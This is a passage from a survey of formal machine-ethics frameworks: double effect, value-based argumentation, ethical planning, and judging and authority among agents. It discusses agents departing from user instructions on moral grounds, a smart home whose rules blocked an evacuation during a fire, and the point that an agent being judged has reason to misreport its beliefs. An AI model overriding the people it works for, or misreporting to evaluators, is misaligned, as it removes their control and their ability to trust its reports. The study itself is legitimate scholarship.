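The framework also contains a rule based on Kant's requirement to treat people as ends and never merely as means. The rule forbids any action that leads to an event that involves someone and is not the action's aim. This is much stricter than Kant's requirement. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would break the rule, because leaving a patient unchanged is not the aim. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) at least distinguishes being treated as a means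 from being treated as an end, using a separate predicate for each.

### The same doctrine in other systems

That formalisation belongs to HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation by listing the available actions, their possible consequences, the utility of each, what the agent intends by each action, and equations that determine which consequences occur. For the trolley, with *a* for "the agent throws the switch", the equations are

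*one dies* := *a*, and *five die* := ¬*a*.

HERA identifies causes with the simple counterfactual test, without Halpern and Pearl's refinement for backup causes. A program then checks whether the description satisfies the formula for each principle and records which conditions failed, so HERA's robot can explain that a lie is wrong because it uses a bad means.

In one of HERA's examples, which resembles the monitoring case, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. Utilitarianism permits the lie and forbids refraining from it. Double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief is the means to his health. HERA's Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It permits both options here, because lying makes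 Mr Smith healthy and not lying spares him a false belief.

A third model, from *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier), can also return the verdict "undetermined". Its consequentialist test accepts a decision only if it brings about both the greater good and the lesser evil. If these criteria favour different decisions, or nobody can compare the consequences, the verdict is undetermined. For the monitoring device, this would be an appropriate verdict if nobody had compared a broken confidence with a risk to health. The 2018 version, in *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018), lets the modeller rank whole fields, for example human lives above strategic goods, to settle comparisons that would otherwise be impossible.

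The three groups all formalise double effect, but they differ on several points.

| | Berreby and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Bonnemains and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A harm is intended if it is a means | The modeller lists the intentions | The agent never wants harm |
| The act of pushing | Indifferent | Depends on the utility assigned to it | Bad |
| Doing nothing about the trolley | Permitted by default | Permissible, or outside the doctrine | Unacceptable |
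| Proportionality | Number of people | Total utility above zero | A relation between facts |

Suppose an agent hates the person on the side track and switches the train in order to kill him. If the modeller lists his death among the agent's intentions, HERA forbids the switch. The other two models permit it because they can represent the motive only when the death is a means to saving the workers, and here it is not.

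The models also disagree substantially about doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues model refraining as an action without direct consequences, so there is nothing to assess under double effect. Their table of verdicts marks it "not applicable", though their text calls it permissible. Bonnemains and colleagues count the five deaths as the effect of deciding to do nothing, and find them disproportionate to the one life it saves. By choosing what to count as a consequence, each group takes a side in the decades-old philosophical debate about whether letting people die is as bad as killing them.

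The verdict can also depend on how a framework defines cause. In another HERA example, an overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. Double effect permits this in HERA because that person would have drowned anyway, so the crew's action did not cause the death. Berreby and colleagues count whatever actually produced a result as its cause, even if something else would otherwise have produced it. A ban on killing that used their definition would forbid throwing the person overboard. Their later paper, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), also brings counterfactuals into the event calculus.

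Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect their own reading of the ethical theories, on which there is no consensus. They argue that formalising a theory is still useful because it shows exactly where the subjective choices are.

### Is proportionality a matter of counting lives?

Bonnemains and colleagues rightly criticised the 2015 model for basing proportionality only on the number of lives saved. The rule compares the number of people involved in a bad event with the number involved in a good one, and forbids the action if the first number is larger. In the monitoring case, the same patient loses confidentiality and gains protection, so the comparison is always one against one, and telling the physician would be proportionate whether the patient risked a headache or a coma. The rule also compares events in pairs, so an action that killed four people in each of two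 accidents would pass if it saved five in a third event, since neither accident involves more than five people.

Bonnemains and colleagues let the modeller state which harms are proportionate to which benefits. They extend this relation to sets of facts in two ways. The "democratic" criterion requires every harm to be proportionate to some benefit. The "elitist" criterion requires that, for every benefit, some harm be proportionate to it. In their example, Sam steals a candy and suffers guilt and punishment. He considers the guilt, but not the punishment, proportionate to the candy, so the theft passes the elitist criterion and fails the democratic one.

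The elitist criterion seems unsuitable for double effect, because adding a harm can never make an action fail it. If Sam also burned down the shop, the theft would still pass because of his guilt. Under the democratic criterion, the result can depend on how the modeller records the harms. Suppose one death is proportionate to saving five people. If the modeller records a hundred deaths as a hundred separate facts, each is proportionate to the rescue, so killing a hundred people to save five passes. If the modeller records them as one fact, "a hundred people die", it presumably fails. Counting lives leaves out a great deal, but any method that replaces it must still take into account how many people are harmed or saved.

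The 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues partly addresses the criticism. It multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for their group and a weight for the right or value at stake, then subtracts the total for bad effects from the total for good ones. A serious risk to health can therefore outweigh a breach of confidentiality even when each affects only one patient. Someone must still supply the weights, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, doubts that any known system could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality on its own.

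### How much the description decides

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a reimplementation of HERA that failed in a way its designers did not expect. The system controlled a smart home and could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. In a fire at night, people needed light to leave. The designers had given safety a utility of 10 and the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity. The principle of double effect forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one, so the system could not turn on the lights and did not start an evacuation.

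The designers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity consumption a separate consequence of the lights being on, which makes the lights themselves neutral and the consumption a side effect. This changes only how the designers divide the fire scenario into variables.

The monitoring device could fail in the same way. If the modeller includes the consequence "the physician learns the secret" and gives it a negative utility, double effect forbids telling however serious the risk, because the physician has to learn about the sweets to treat the patient, which makes a bad consequence the means to a good one. The modeller could also reasonably treat the physician's learning as neutral, and the broken confidence and the treatment as two separate effects. The doctrine then permits telling as long as the benefit is large enough. Even the verdict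 on pushing depends on how the modeller describes the events. In the 2015 model, a single collision kills the onlooker and stops the train. If his death were a separate event that followed the collision, it would not be the means of saving anyone, and the doctrine would permit pushing.

Some researchers propose that the people affected by a system should review and approve its rules. Dennis and Fisher doubt that this is enough, because many people would have approved the smart home's rules without noticing the problem. They recommend verifying that the program applies its chosen theory correctly, and also checking specific scenarios where people agree on the answer, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire. The smart home would have passed the first check, since it applied double effect exactly as written.

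### When the principles disagree

Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for building several principles into one robot. An action that satisfies all of them is more likely to be acceptable to more people, different robots can be given different moral outlooks, and a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human. The monitoring device could ask for help in this way if someone other than the patient and the physician were available to answer. Otherwise it needs a rule for choosing among the verdicts, and HERA does not include one. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, classifies HERA as a hybrid system with an "unspecified hierarchy". Ranking the principles in advance would resolve the conflict, but it would mean assuming the kind of priority that the principles were supposed to justify.

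HERA can represent uncertainty about what is good. In one example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths, and considers the four combinations equally likely. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing. It considers each reaction four times as likely if the corresponding value judgement is correct. Its confidence that baking a cake is permissible rises to 0.8 under utilitarianism and 0.96 under the Pareto principle. For killing three people, the figures are 0.2 and 0.36. The robot still has no information about which principle to follow.

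*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with uncertain outcomes. It represents each ethical theory as a "moral consideration", which consists of a kind of moral worth, a function that assigns worth to each change of state, a method of combining worth with probabilities, and a preference relation. Worth is a number for act utilitarianism, but other theories can use a different kind, so the planner does not have to express them all as utilities from the start.

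### Agents that depart from their orders

A designer can also combine principles by fixed rules and observe how the agent behaves. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five simulated rescue agents, four of which could depart from their user's instructions on moral grounds. Each scenario was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five 4-by-4 hazard zones. The user assigned the agent one victim. Each victim had to be picked up within 45 time units, and the agent could carry two at once. Entering a hazard zone violated a norm. All five agents ran on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with five time units added for each hazardous cell and once without.

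| Agent | Picks up other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victims rescued, no time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The three hazard-avoiding agents never violated the norm. When hazards slowed agents down, the deontic agent rescued 81.3 per cent of assigned victims and the amoral agent 72.6 per cent. The deontic agent's advantage came entirely from this delay. Without it, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, while the hazard-avoiding deontic agent failed to rescue almost a fifth. The hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the unrescued victims were probably in the fire, where the norm required the agent to leave them.

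The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it involves no forbidden rescue, raises utility and leaves enough time for the assigned victim. Without the time cost, it rescued an average of 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which lacks the last condition. With the time cost, it rescued the most victims of all five agents and 81.2 per cent of its assigned victims.

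Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take the results to show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning, but their utilitarian agent is short-sighted. It assigns 100 points for each victim delivered to safety and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts 100 for each death. When it considers a detour, it compares the present with the moment just after picking up the new victim, so it leaves out the assigned victim's death if that victim's deadline expires later. An act utilitarian in the sense defined above would count that death, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a fault in this agent's planning than of a fault in utilitarianism.

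The dutiful agent's rule also fixes in advance whether an assigned victim takes priority over a larger number of others. Suppose the user has assigned the agent to save John, and the agent could save two other victims instead but would then reach John too late. The agent rejects both detours and saves John, while an act utilitarian agent would save the other two. John has priority because the user named him, perhaps without knowing that the others were there.

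## Values and arguments

The dutiful rescue agent saves John because its designers decided that an assigned victim comes first. Citing another rule would be a poor way to justify that priority to the people it leaves behind. People usually defend a priority by citing a value, such as loyalty to the user or equal concern for every life.

A device either follows the norm "tell the physician about every risk" or breaks it, but it can respect a value such as privacy to a greater or lesser degree, for example by sending the physician one blood sugar reading instead of a whole conversation. It can also leave a value unaffected, and Boissier and colleagues point out that avoiding a betrayal of a value is not the same as promoting it. A device that passes nothing on has not betrayed the patient's privacy, while one that encrypts its records has promoted it. Several acts can serve the same value.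 Encrypting, staying silent and asking for permission all serve privacy, so someone who cares about it still has to choose among them and consider what else is at stake.

The psychological studies that Boissier and colleagues review suggest that people everywhere hold much the same values but rank them differently, and that one person's ranking shifts with the situation. A formalism for values therefore needs to record whose ranking it uses.

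### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a graph. The nodes are arguments, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. The graph leaves out what the arguments are about. A set of arguments

- is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks a member of the set;
- *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument;
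- is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members;
- is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it;
- is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

Suppose the arguments "tell the physician, because there is a risk" and "stay silent, because the patient asked for secrecy" attack each other. Each is a stable extension by itself, just as each of the two default rules gave an extension. If we add "the patient has withdrawn the request", which attacks the argument for silence, the only stable extension contains the new argument and the argument for telling. If there are three arguments and each attacks the next in a ring, there is no stable extension. Accepting the first means rejecting the second, which means accepting the third, but the third attacks the first.

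### Letting the audience decide

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, objected that in moral and legal debate an argument can attack another without defeating it. One person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because enterprise deserves its reward. Neither will withdraw, and each may even grant that the other has a point. He therefore attached a value to each argument and added a ranking of the values, which belongs to an *audience*:

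*A* defeats *B* for an audience if and only if *A* attacks *B* and the audience does not rank *B*'s value above *A*'s.

Dung's definitions then apply with "defeats" in place of "attacks". Take three arguments about the monitoring device:

- *A* (health): The device should stay silent, because this morning's blood sugar reading was normal.
- *B* (health): The patient has eaten sweets since then, so that reading is out of date and the device should tell the physician.
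- *C* (privacy): The device knows about the sweets only because the patient confided in it, so it may not use this information.

*B* attacks *A*, and *C* attacks *B*.

| Audience | Successful attacks | Accepts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, who ranks health above privacy | *B* on *A* | *B* and *C* | Tell |
| Patient, who ranks privacy above health | *B* on *A*, *C* on *B* | *A* and *C* | Stay silent |

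The two audiences agree on the facts and on the attacks, so their disagreement comes from how they rank the values. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, unless the graph contains a cycle of arguments that all share one value. In any other cycle, some argument attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The proof assumes that the audience can compare the values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) also allows audiences with only a partial ordering, and a patient who has not decided between health and privacy may still have two preferred extensions.

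A ranking of values must not let people dismiss facts they dislike, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon give factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank highest. The patient can still rank privacy above health but cannot use that preference to deny having eaten the sweets.

Audiences with different rankings sometimes reach the same conclusion. Bench-Capon analyses the case of Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses her insulin.

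| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Hal may take the insulin to save his life | Life | *d*, *f* |
| *b* | Hal may take it only if he compensates Carla | Property | *a*, *e* |
| *c* | Hal may take it even if he is too poor to compensate her | Life | *b* |
| *d* | Poverty does not excuse theft | Property | *c* |
| *e* | Hal endangers Carla, who may need the insulin | Life | *a* |
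| *f* | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | *c* |

An audience that puts life first accepts *b*, *d*, *e* and *f*, and one that puts property first accepts *b*, *d* and *f*. Both conclude that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it. Bench-Capon calls arguments that every audience accepts *objectively acceptable*. But if Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, *e* no longer applies and the two audiences disagree. The audience that puts life first now accepts *a* and *c*, and so concludes that Hal owes nothing if he is poor, while the audience that puts property first still accepts *b*, *d* and *f*.

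### Arguments that lose without being refuted

In the example of the device, the physician accepts both *B* and *C*, although *C* attacks *B*. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend accepting both an argument and its attacker. In one of their cases, a government ranks saving lives above freedom and installs speed cameras. The objection that cameras intrude on privacy does not defeat the argument for installing them, but nothing defeats the objection either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the objection "ineffective", meaning that the government must acknowledge it but need not act on it. The objection can still affect the choice. If the government can also afford to save lives by educating drivers, Atkinson and Bench-Capon recommend education, because it leaves privacy intact. This resembles Ross's view that a defeated duty keeps some force.

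Ordinary people seem to reason differently. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* describes four experiments with Argentine students. In the last, 74 students considered a criminal trial with the same structure as the example above. One piece of evidence suggests that the accused is innocent, a second piece shows that he is guilty, and the third argument is that the police obtained the second piece illegally. Students who ranked evidence above legality should have accepted both the argument for guilt and the argument about legality, but about two thirds of them did not accept the latter.

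The theory never predicted a student's exact set of arguments. This was a harsh test, because every predicted set contained two arguments and most students seem to have named only one when asked for the "winning" arguments. But the theory also did badly on an easier test. Among students who ranked the two values differently, about 35 per cent chose at least one argument from the predicted set. A simpler rule, that people choose an argument for their favourite value, was right 77 per cent of the time in one group and 64 per cent in the other. The experimenters conclude that the theory describes people poorly but may still be a sound standard for them. The result is still a concern for a device that has to explain itself to patients, because a patient who hears that the device "accepts" the argument from privacy may not expect it to call the physician.

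### ETHICAA's six kinds of argument

Value-based argumentation takes the ranking of values as given. Boissier and colleagues wanted a device to argue about which values matter in its current situation, so their 2017 model makes values the subject of arguments. The model has six kinds of argument, some of which can support others as well as attack them.

| Kind | Content | Can attack | Can support |
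|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A fact | Any argument whose condition it contradicts | Nothing |
| Instrumental | Carrying out a plan, or not | Incompatible plans, norms whose condition the plan removes, arguments that assume the opposite decision | Nothing |
| Explanatory | A desire | Incompatible desires and plans | Plans that fulfil it |
| Normative | An obligation or prohibition | Plans that break it, conflicting norms | Nothing |
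| Moral | An act or state betrays or promotes a value | If a betrayal: arguments that lead to it, except facts | If a promotion: arguments that lead to it, except facts |
| Value | A value matters in this situation | Nothing | Moral arguments about that value |

Some of these restrictions are ethical positions. Boissier and colleagues do not allow norms to attack desires, because they hold that the law should not dictate what people want. They allow betrayals to attack but promotions only to support, because they consider it more important to avoid doing bad than to try to do good.

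In their version of the monitoring case, eating sweets threatens the patient's health. The device can inform the physician of a threat the physician does not know about, and it can promise secrecy if the patient has asked for it. It desires that the physician know the patient's state, and a norm obliges it to report threats. Informing the physician violates privacy, and doing so while promising secrecy violates honesty. Honesty always matters, but privacy matters only if the patient's health is not threatened.

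Each argument then receives a strength. Let ρ(*B*) be a starting weight that depends on how highly the designer ranks *B*'s kind. The program sets Bur (burden) and Def (defence) to 1 for every argument and recalculates them repeatedly until they settle:

Bur(*A*) = 1 + the sum of 1/Bur(*B*) over all attackers *B* of *A*

Def(*A*) = 1 + the sum of ρ(*B*)/Def(*B*) over all supporters *B* of *A*

strength(*A*) = Def(*A*) − Bur(*A*)

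An attacker defeats its target unless the attacker is weaker, but facts and decisions always defeat arguments whose conditions they contradict.

The moral argument that informing the physician betrays privacy has no attackers, so its burden is 1. One value argument supports it, "privacy matters if there is no threat". With ρ = ½ for value arguments, its defence is 1 + ½ = 1.5 and its strength is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as in the published table. The value argument has no supporters and one attacker, the fact that there is a threat, so its strength is 1 − 2 = −1.

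### Checking the two situations

Boissier and colleagues report a single stable extension for the case where the patient has asked for secrecy and is eating sweets. In it, the device informs the physician without promising the patient secrecy. The device can explain that its designers built it to inform the physician, and that it violates the patient's privacy but remains honest.

This decision is sensible, but it does not follow from the published definitions and strengths. The privacy argument attacks the plan to inform the physician. Its strength is 0.5 and the plan's is −0.09, so it defeats the plan, and a stable extension cannot contain both. Nothing attacks the privacy argument, so every stable extension contains it and the device should stay silent. The problem is that Def ignores attackers, so the value argument still supports the privacy argument after being defeated by a fact. The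 rule that privacy stops mattering when there is a threat therefore has no effect on the privacy argument's strength. Letting a moral argument attack only while the agent accepts a value argument that supports it should give the intended decision.

In the other situation, the patient has asked for secrecy but is not eating sweets. The model allows three options, which are to promise secrecy and stay silent, to report without promising, or to neither promise nor report. These correspond to three stable extensions, and Boissier and colleagues describe this as a moral dilemma between two equally important values.

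All three extensions still list the argument that the patient is eating sweets. This looks like a copying error, and removing the argument changes none of the decisions. More seriously, the extension where the device informs the physician contains a contradiction. The plan to inform requires a threat to the patient's health, while the accepted argument that privacy matters requires that there be none. If there is no threat, the plan is unavailable, and the device stays silent in both remaining extensions.

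Even with all three extensions, the situation is not a dilemma in the strict sense, because under the model's rules the device can stay silent without violating privacy or honesty, whether or not it promises secrecy. Silence only leaves its desire to inform the physician unfulfilled. The three extensions show that the device has not settled on an option, which fits only the looser of the 2017 report's two usages of "dilemma".

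The situation with the sweets is closer to a real conflict because the norm requires telling and privacy counts against it, although the situation has only one extension. But the model cannot represent a clash between the values of privacy and health, because it includes health only as a fact, a desire and a norm.

The strengths are also hard to interpret. An argument with no supporters has strength −1 if it has one unattacked attacker and −2 if it has two, so stating the same objection twice makes it count double. The model does something similar automatically. It turns the rule about privacy into one argument, but the rule that informing and promising together betray honesty into three, because that rule mentions two acts. An argument's strength therefore depends partly on how the modeller phrased the rules.

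### Weighing facts instead of principles

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, represent ethical principles as assumptions in assumption-based argumentation. In this framework, an argument derives a conclusion from assumptions by fixed rules, and it attacks another argument by deriving the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. They give weights only to facts about the situation, not to the principles.

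In one example, a care robot brings medicine to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. Beneficence and the risk to the patient support giving the medicine, while respect for autonomy and the refusal support withholding it. Giving medicine to someone who refuses it contradicts respect for autonomy, and withholding it from someone at risk contradicts beneficence. There are two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient does not refuse, the only extension contains both principles, and the robot gives the medicine.

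Baldi and colleagues then give the risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. A conclusion takes the lowest weight among the facts behind it, so giving the medicine has a weight of 7 and withholding it has a weight of 9. Both attacks between the principles depend on the risk, so each has a weight of 7. The user can also set an *inconsistency budget*, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a chosen weight. With a budget of 7, the program finds another extension that contains both principles and supports both giving and withholding the medicine. The robot cannot act on this extension, but it shows the user how much inconsistency they would have to accept to keep both principles. Baldi and colleagues interpret the weights of 9 and 7 as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal, which a human can override.

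One number measures how likely or serious the harm is, and the other measures how firmly the patient refuses. Comparing them requires assuming how firm a refusal must be to balance a given risk. That assumption sets a priority between autonomy and beneficence, which Baldi and colleagues wanted to leave open. If they had rated refusals from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the refusal would have weighed 4.5 and the recommendation would have been to give the medicine.

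The recommendation also depends on the estimate of risk. In the weighted example, Baldi and colleagues assume a 70 per cent risk for a patient who scores 90 per cent for severity of illness and 80 per cent for reduced mental capacity. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report that their risk assessment system rates a patient with these scores at 95 per cent risk, and at that level giving the medicine would outweigh withholding it. The patient's reduced mental capacity affects only the estimate of risk, although many physicians would say that it also makes the refusal count for less.

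### Values as conditions on whole plans

Whether the device respects a value can depend on the order in which it acts. For example, it matters whether the device gets the patient's agreement before telling the physician or asks only afterwards. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) therefore represents values as formulas of linear temporal logic, which are true or false of an entire course of events. G*p* means that *p* holds now and at every later moment, and F*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment.

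For the monitoring device, with *r* for "there is a risk", *t* for "the device has told the physician" and *c* for "the patient has consented", we might write:

- *Health:* G(*r* → F*t*). Whenever there is a risk, the device tells the physician sooner or later.
- *Strict secrecy:* G¬*t*. The device never tells the physician.
- *Secrecy without consent:* G(*t* → *c*). The device tells the physician only if the patient has consented.

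A situation is a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies all the agent's values. If there is a risk at the start, health and strict secrecy conflict. If secrecy is required only in the absence of consent, it does not conflict with health as long as the device can obtain consent, because the device can ask first and then tell. Grandi and colleagues assume that the environment is known and the effect of every action is certain, so the modeller has to decide in advance whether the patient will agree.

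They also distinguish between conflicts that depend on the initial situation, conflicts that arise in every initial situation, and *logical* conflicts, which arise no matter what the agent's actions can do. Health and strict secrecy are not in logical conflict, because both hold if there is never a risk.

To choose a plan in a conflict, the agent sorts its values into levels and compares plans at the highest level first. A lower level matters only if the plans satisfy the same values at every level above it. In the example by Grandi and colleagues, someone blocks a robot delivering blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger is at the top level, above avoiding annoyance. The robot also has a desire to arrive without delay. If this desire ranks last, the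 robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank the desire above avoiding annoyance, and the robot then sounds the horn, except near the theatre.

This framework distinguishes conflict from indecision, which a count of extensions does not. If the device can alert either of two equally good physicians, it has two best plans but no conflict, because each plan satisfies all of the device's values. If the device ranks health above strict secrecy, it has one best plan, but a conflict remains because that plan does not satisfy secrecy. If both values are at the same level, neither plan is better, and each sacrifices a value that the other satisfies. This last case matches the strict definition of a dilemma if the modeller put the values at the same level because neither overrides the other, rather than because nobody had compared them.

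Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, so the computing time probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Comparing two given plans is easy, and the robot can explain its choice by naming the value or set of values that determined it.

Grandi and colleagues concede that their language is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy to different degrees. A device that sends the physician one blood sugar reading violates strict secrecy just as much as one that sends the whole conversation. The modeller can partly fix this by splitting secrecy into separate formulas for readings and conversations and counting how many a plan satisfies, but the count then depends on how finely the modeller splits the value.

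## Conflicts between agents

A ranking of values determines what the monitoring device should do, but someone must first choose the ranking. The patient, the physician and the hospital may each prefer a different one. They may also disagree about the facts or about who is entitled to decide, and the results of each one's actions can depend on what the others do.

### Judging what another agent did

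Suppose a supervising program at the hospital discovers that the device kept a risk from the physician, and has to judge whether this was wrong. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a procedure that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. It has four stages:

1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the situation and desires about what should happen.
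2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions are feasible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. *Goodness.* It labels actions by means of values and moral rules. Giving something to a poor person supports the value of generosity, for example, and a moral rule may label generosity to the poor as moral. The labels can be finer, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".
4. *Rightness.* Each of the agent's ethical principles accepts or rejects each action. The agent has an order of preference among the principles, which it uses to select the rightful action.

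Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last stage with a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A hides in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is, and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with C.

| B's options | Some rule or desire favours it | No rule forbids it | Double effect allows it |
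|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B ranks double effect first, the absence of a forbidding rule second and the presence of a favourable rule third. Telling the truth and refusing both pass the first test, but only refusing passes the second, so B refuses. Refusing also passes the third test, so it would win under any order. If B could not refuse, B would tell the truth and give A away. Constant thought that B may lie, but telling the truth passes every test that lying passes, so no ordering of these principles favours the lie.

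To judge someone else, an agent runs the same procedure and compares the result with what the other agent did. In the program that Cointe and colleagues wrote, Robin Hood believes that Paul is poor and Peter is not, and concludes that he should give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter. Robin can judge him in three ways:

- *Blind judgement.* Robin uses his own beliefs, moral rules and principles. He finds Little John's action unethical.
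- *Partly informed judgement.* Robin replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and with these beliefs Robin finds the action ethical. A judge can also borrow the other agent's moral rules, for instance to judge a physician by a code of medical ethics, or the other agent's principles.
- *Fully informed judgement.* Robin replaces everything, and so reproduces Little John's own reasoning.

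A judge can find the source of a disagreement by replacing one component at a time. Robin's verdict changes when he adopts Little John's beliefs, so their dispute is about who is poor. If the hospital's program adopted the device's beliefs and still condemned the device's silence, the two would differ about ethics as well.

Full information doesn't make the verdict fairer, because the judge also adopts the agent's ethic. An agent that acts consistently on a cruel ethic therefore passes. The test is better suited to finding agents that violate their own standards. Like the doxastic ought, it also takes the agent's beliefs as given, even if they were formed carelessly. Cointe and colleagues leave open how the judge obtains the information it needs, and an agent that wants a favourable verdict has a reason to misreport what it believed.

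The verdicts are also crude because the model has no degrees of rightfulness, a limitation that Cointe and colleagues acknowledge and planned to address. Robin judges any action unethical if it is not the one he would have chosen, so he would judge an outlaw who merely waited as harshly as one who robbed Paul. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* builds on the procedure by having agents use their judgements to form an image of how ethically others behave, which then guides their cooperation.

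### Conflicts that exist only in someone's beliefs

Robin and Little John disagree because at least one of them is wrong about who is poor. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict in a way that allows for such errors. It adopts a model by Damm and colleagues in which every agent has possible actions, goals in order of priority, and beliefs that may be false. An agent is in conflict if, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly satisfies its goals better than the others.

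The model contains the true state of the world as well as the agents' beliefs, so it can separate *actual* conflicts from *believed* ones. If a conflict is believed but not actual, some solution satisfies everyone, but the agents don't know it. Suppose the patient has withdrawn the request for secrecy, but the message has not reached the device. The device believes it must break either a duty of confidence or a duty to report, although it could now report without wronging anyone. Better communication would end this conflict. If instead the original request has not arrived, there is an actual conflict that the device doesn't know about, and better communication would reveal it.

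Rakow and colleagues also describe a conflict as a situation in which no option satisfies all the relevant goals or values. This seems closer to what people mean by an ethical conflict, because the first description also covers mere indecision, such as choosing between two equally good physicians.

Rakow and colleagues distinguish three things an agent can do when it detects a conflict. It can *resolve* the conflict by choosing an action, *delegate* it by making somebody else responsible for resolving it, or *transfer* it by handing over control. A monitoring device that asks an ethics officer whether to break a confidence, and then carries out the answer, delegates the decision but keeps control of the message. A car that gives the steering back to its driver transfers control. Designers would specify in advance where a car may decide for itself, which goals have priority there, and when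 it must hand over control, in what Rakow and colleagues call a value-aligned operational design domain.

Rakow and colleagues treat a conflict within one agent as a conflict between two. The second agent is imaginary, and its goals represent the first agent's moral and social obligations. Unlike a real opponent, it cannot interfere, so the first agent can always disregard it. They ask how often an agent may do so before it counts as misaligned. One possibility they mention is a quota, under which a car might put the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance it drives. A quota makes some sense for exhaust fumes, which add up over a journey. It would be a poor rule for confidentiality, because a patient whose secret a device has revealed gains nothing from the secrets it has kept for others.

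### Who holds the authority

Delegation and transfer both raise the question of who is responsible for the result. In their 2017 report, Boissier and colleagues represent this with *Petri nets*. A Petri net consists of places, which stand for states or resources, and transitions, which stand for events. A place contains a token while its state holds or its resource is available. An event can occur only if every place leading to it has a token. When it occurs, it uses up those tokens and puts tokens in the places that follow. If two events need the same token, only one can happen. Boissier and colleagues treat values as resources, so a decision that betrays a value uses up that value's token.

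In one example, a failing drone can crash either on an outpost where its operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator and the drone's decision program each have a token for minimising civilian casualties, but only the operator has one for sparing relatives. Both can make a decision, but only the one with the single authority token can carry it out.

In one run, the program starts with the authority and chooses the outpost. The operator chooses the village, which uses up the operator's casualties token, then takes back the authority and crashes the drone on the village. The final state of the net shows who decided what, which values each betrayed in deciding, and who acted. Boissier and colleagues hold that the action, "and therefore the accountability", belongs to whoever has the authority.

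If the operator had not intervened, the drone would have hit the outpost, but the operator's casualties token would still be gone and the token for sparing relatives would still be in place, because the tokens depend on decisions, not events. Boissier and colleagues point out that the value betrayed in an agent's reasoning may differ from the value betrayed by the crash, and suggest attaching values to the execution instead of the reasoning, or to both.

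Authority alone also seems too simple a basis for accountability. An operator who could take back control but watches the program make a terrible choice shares responsibility for it, even though the program has the token. There is also a legal problem because, according to the same report, artificial agents are goods and not legal persons. Someone else must therefore be liable for what they do, for instance under the rules on defective products. The net also does not specify who may take authority from whom, which is the main point in dispute when a patient orders the device not to tell the physician.

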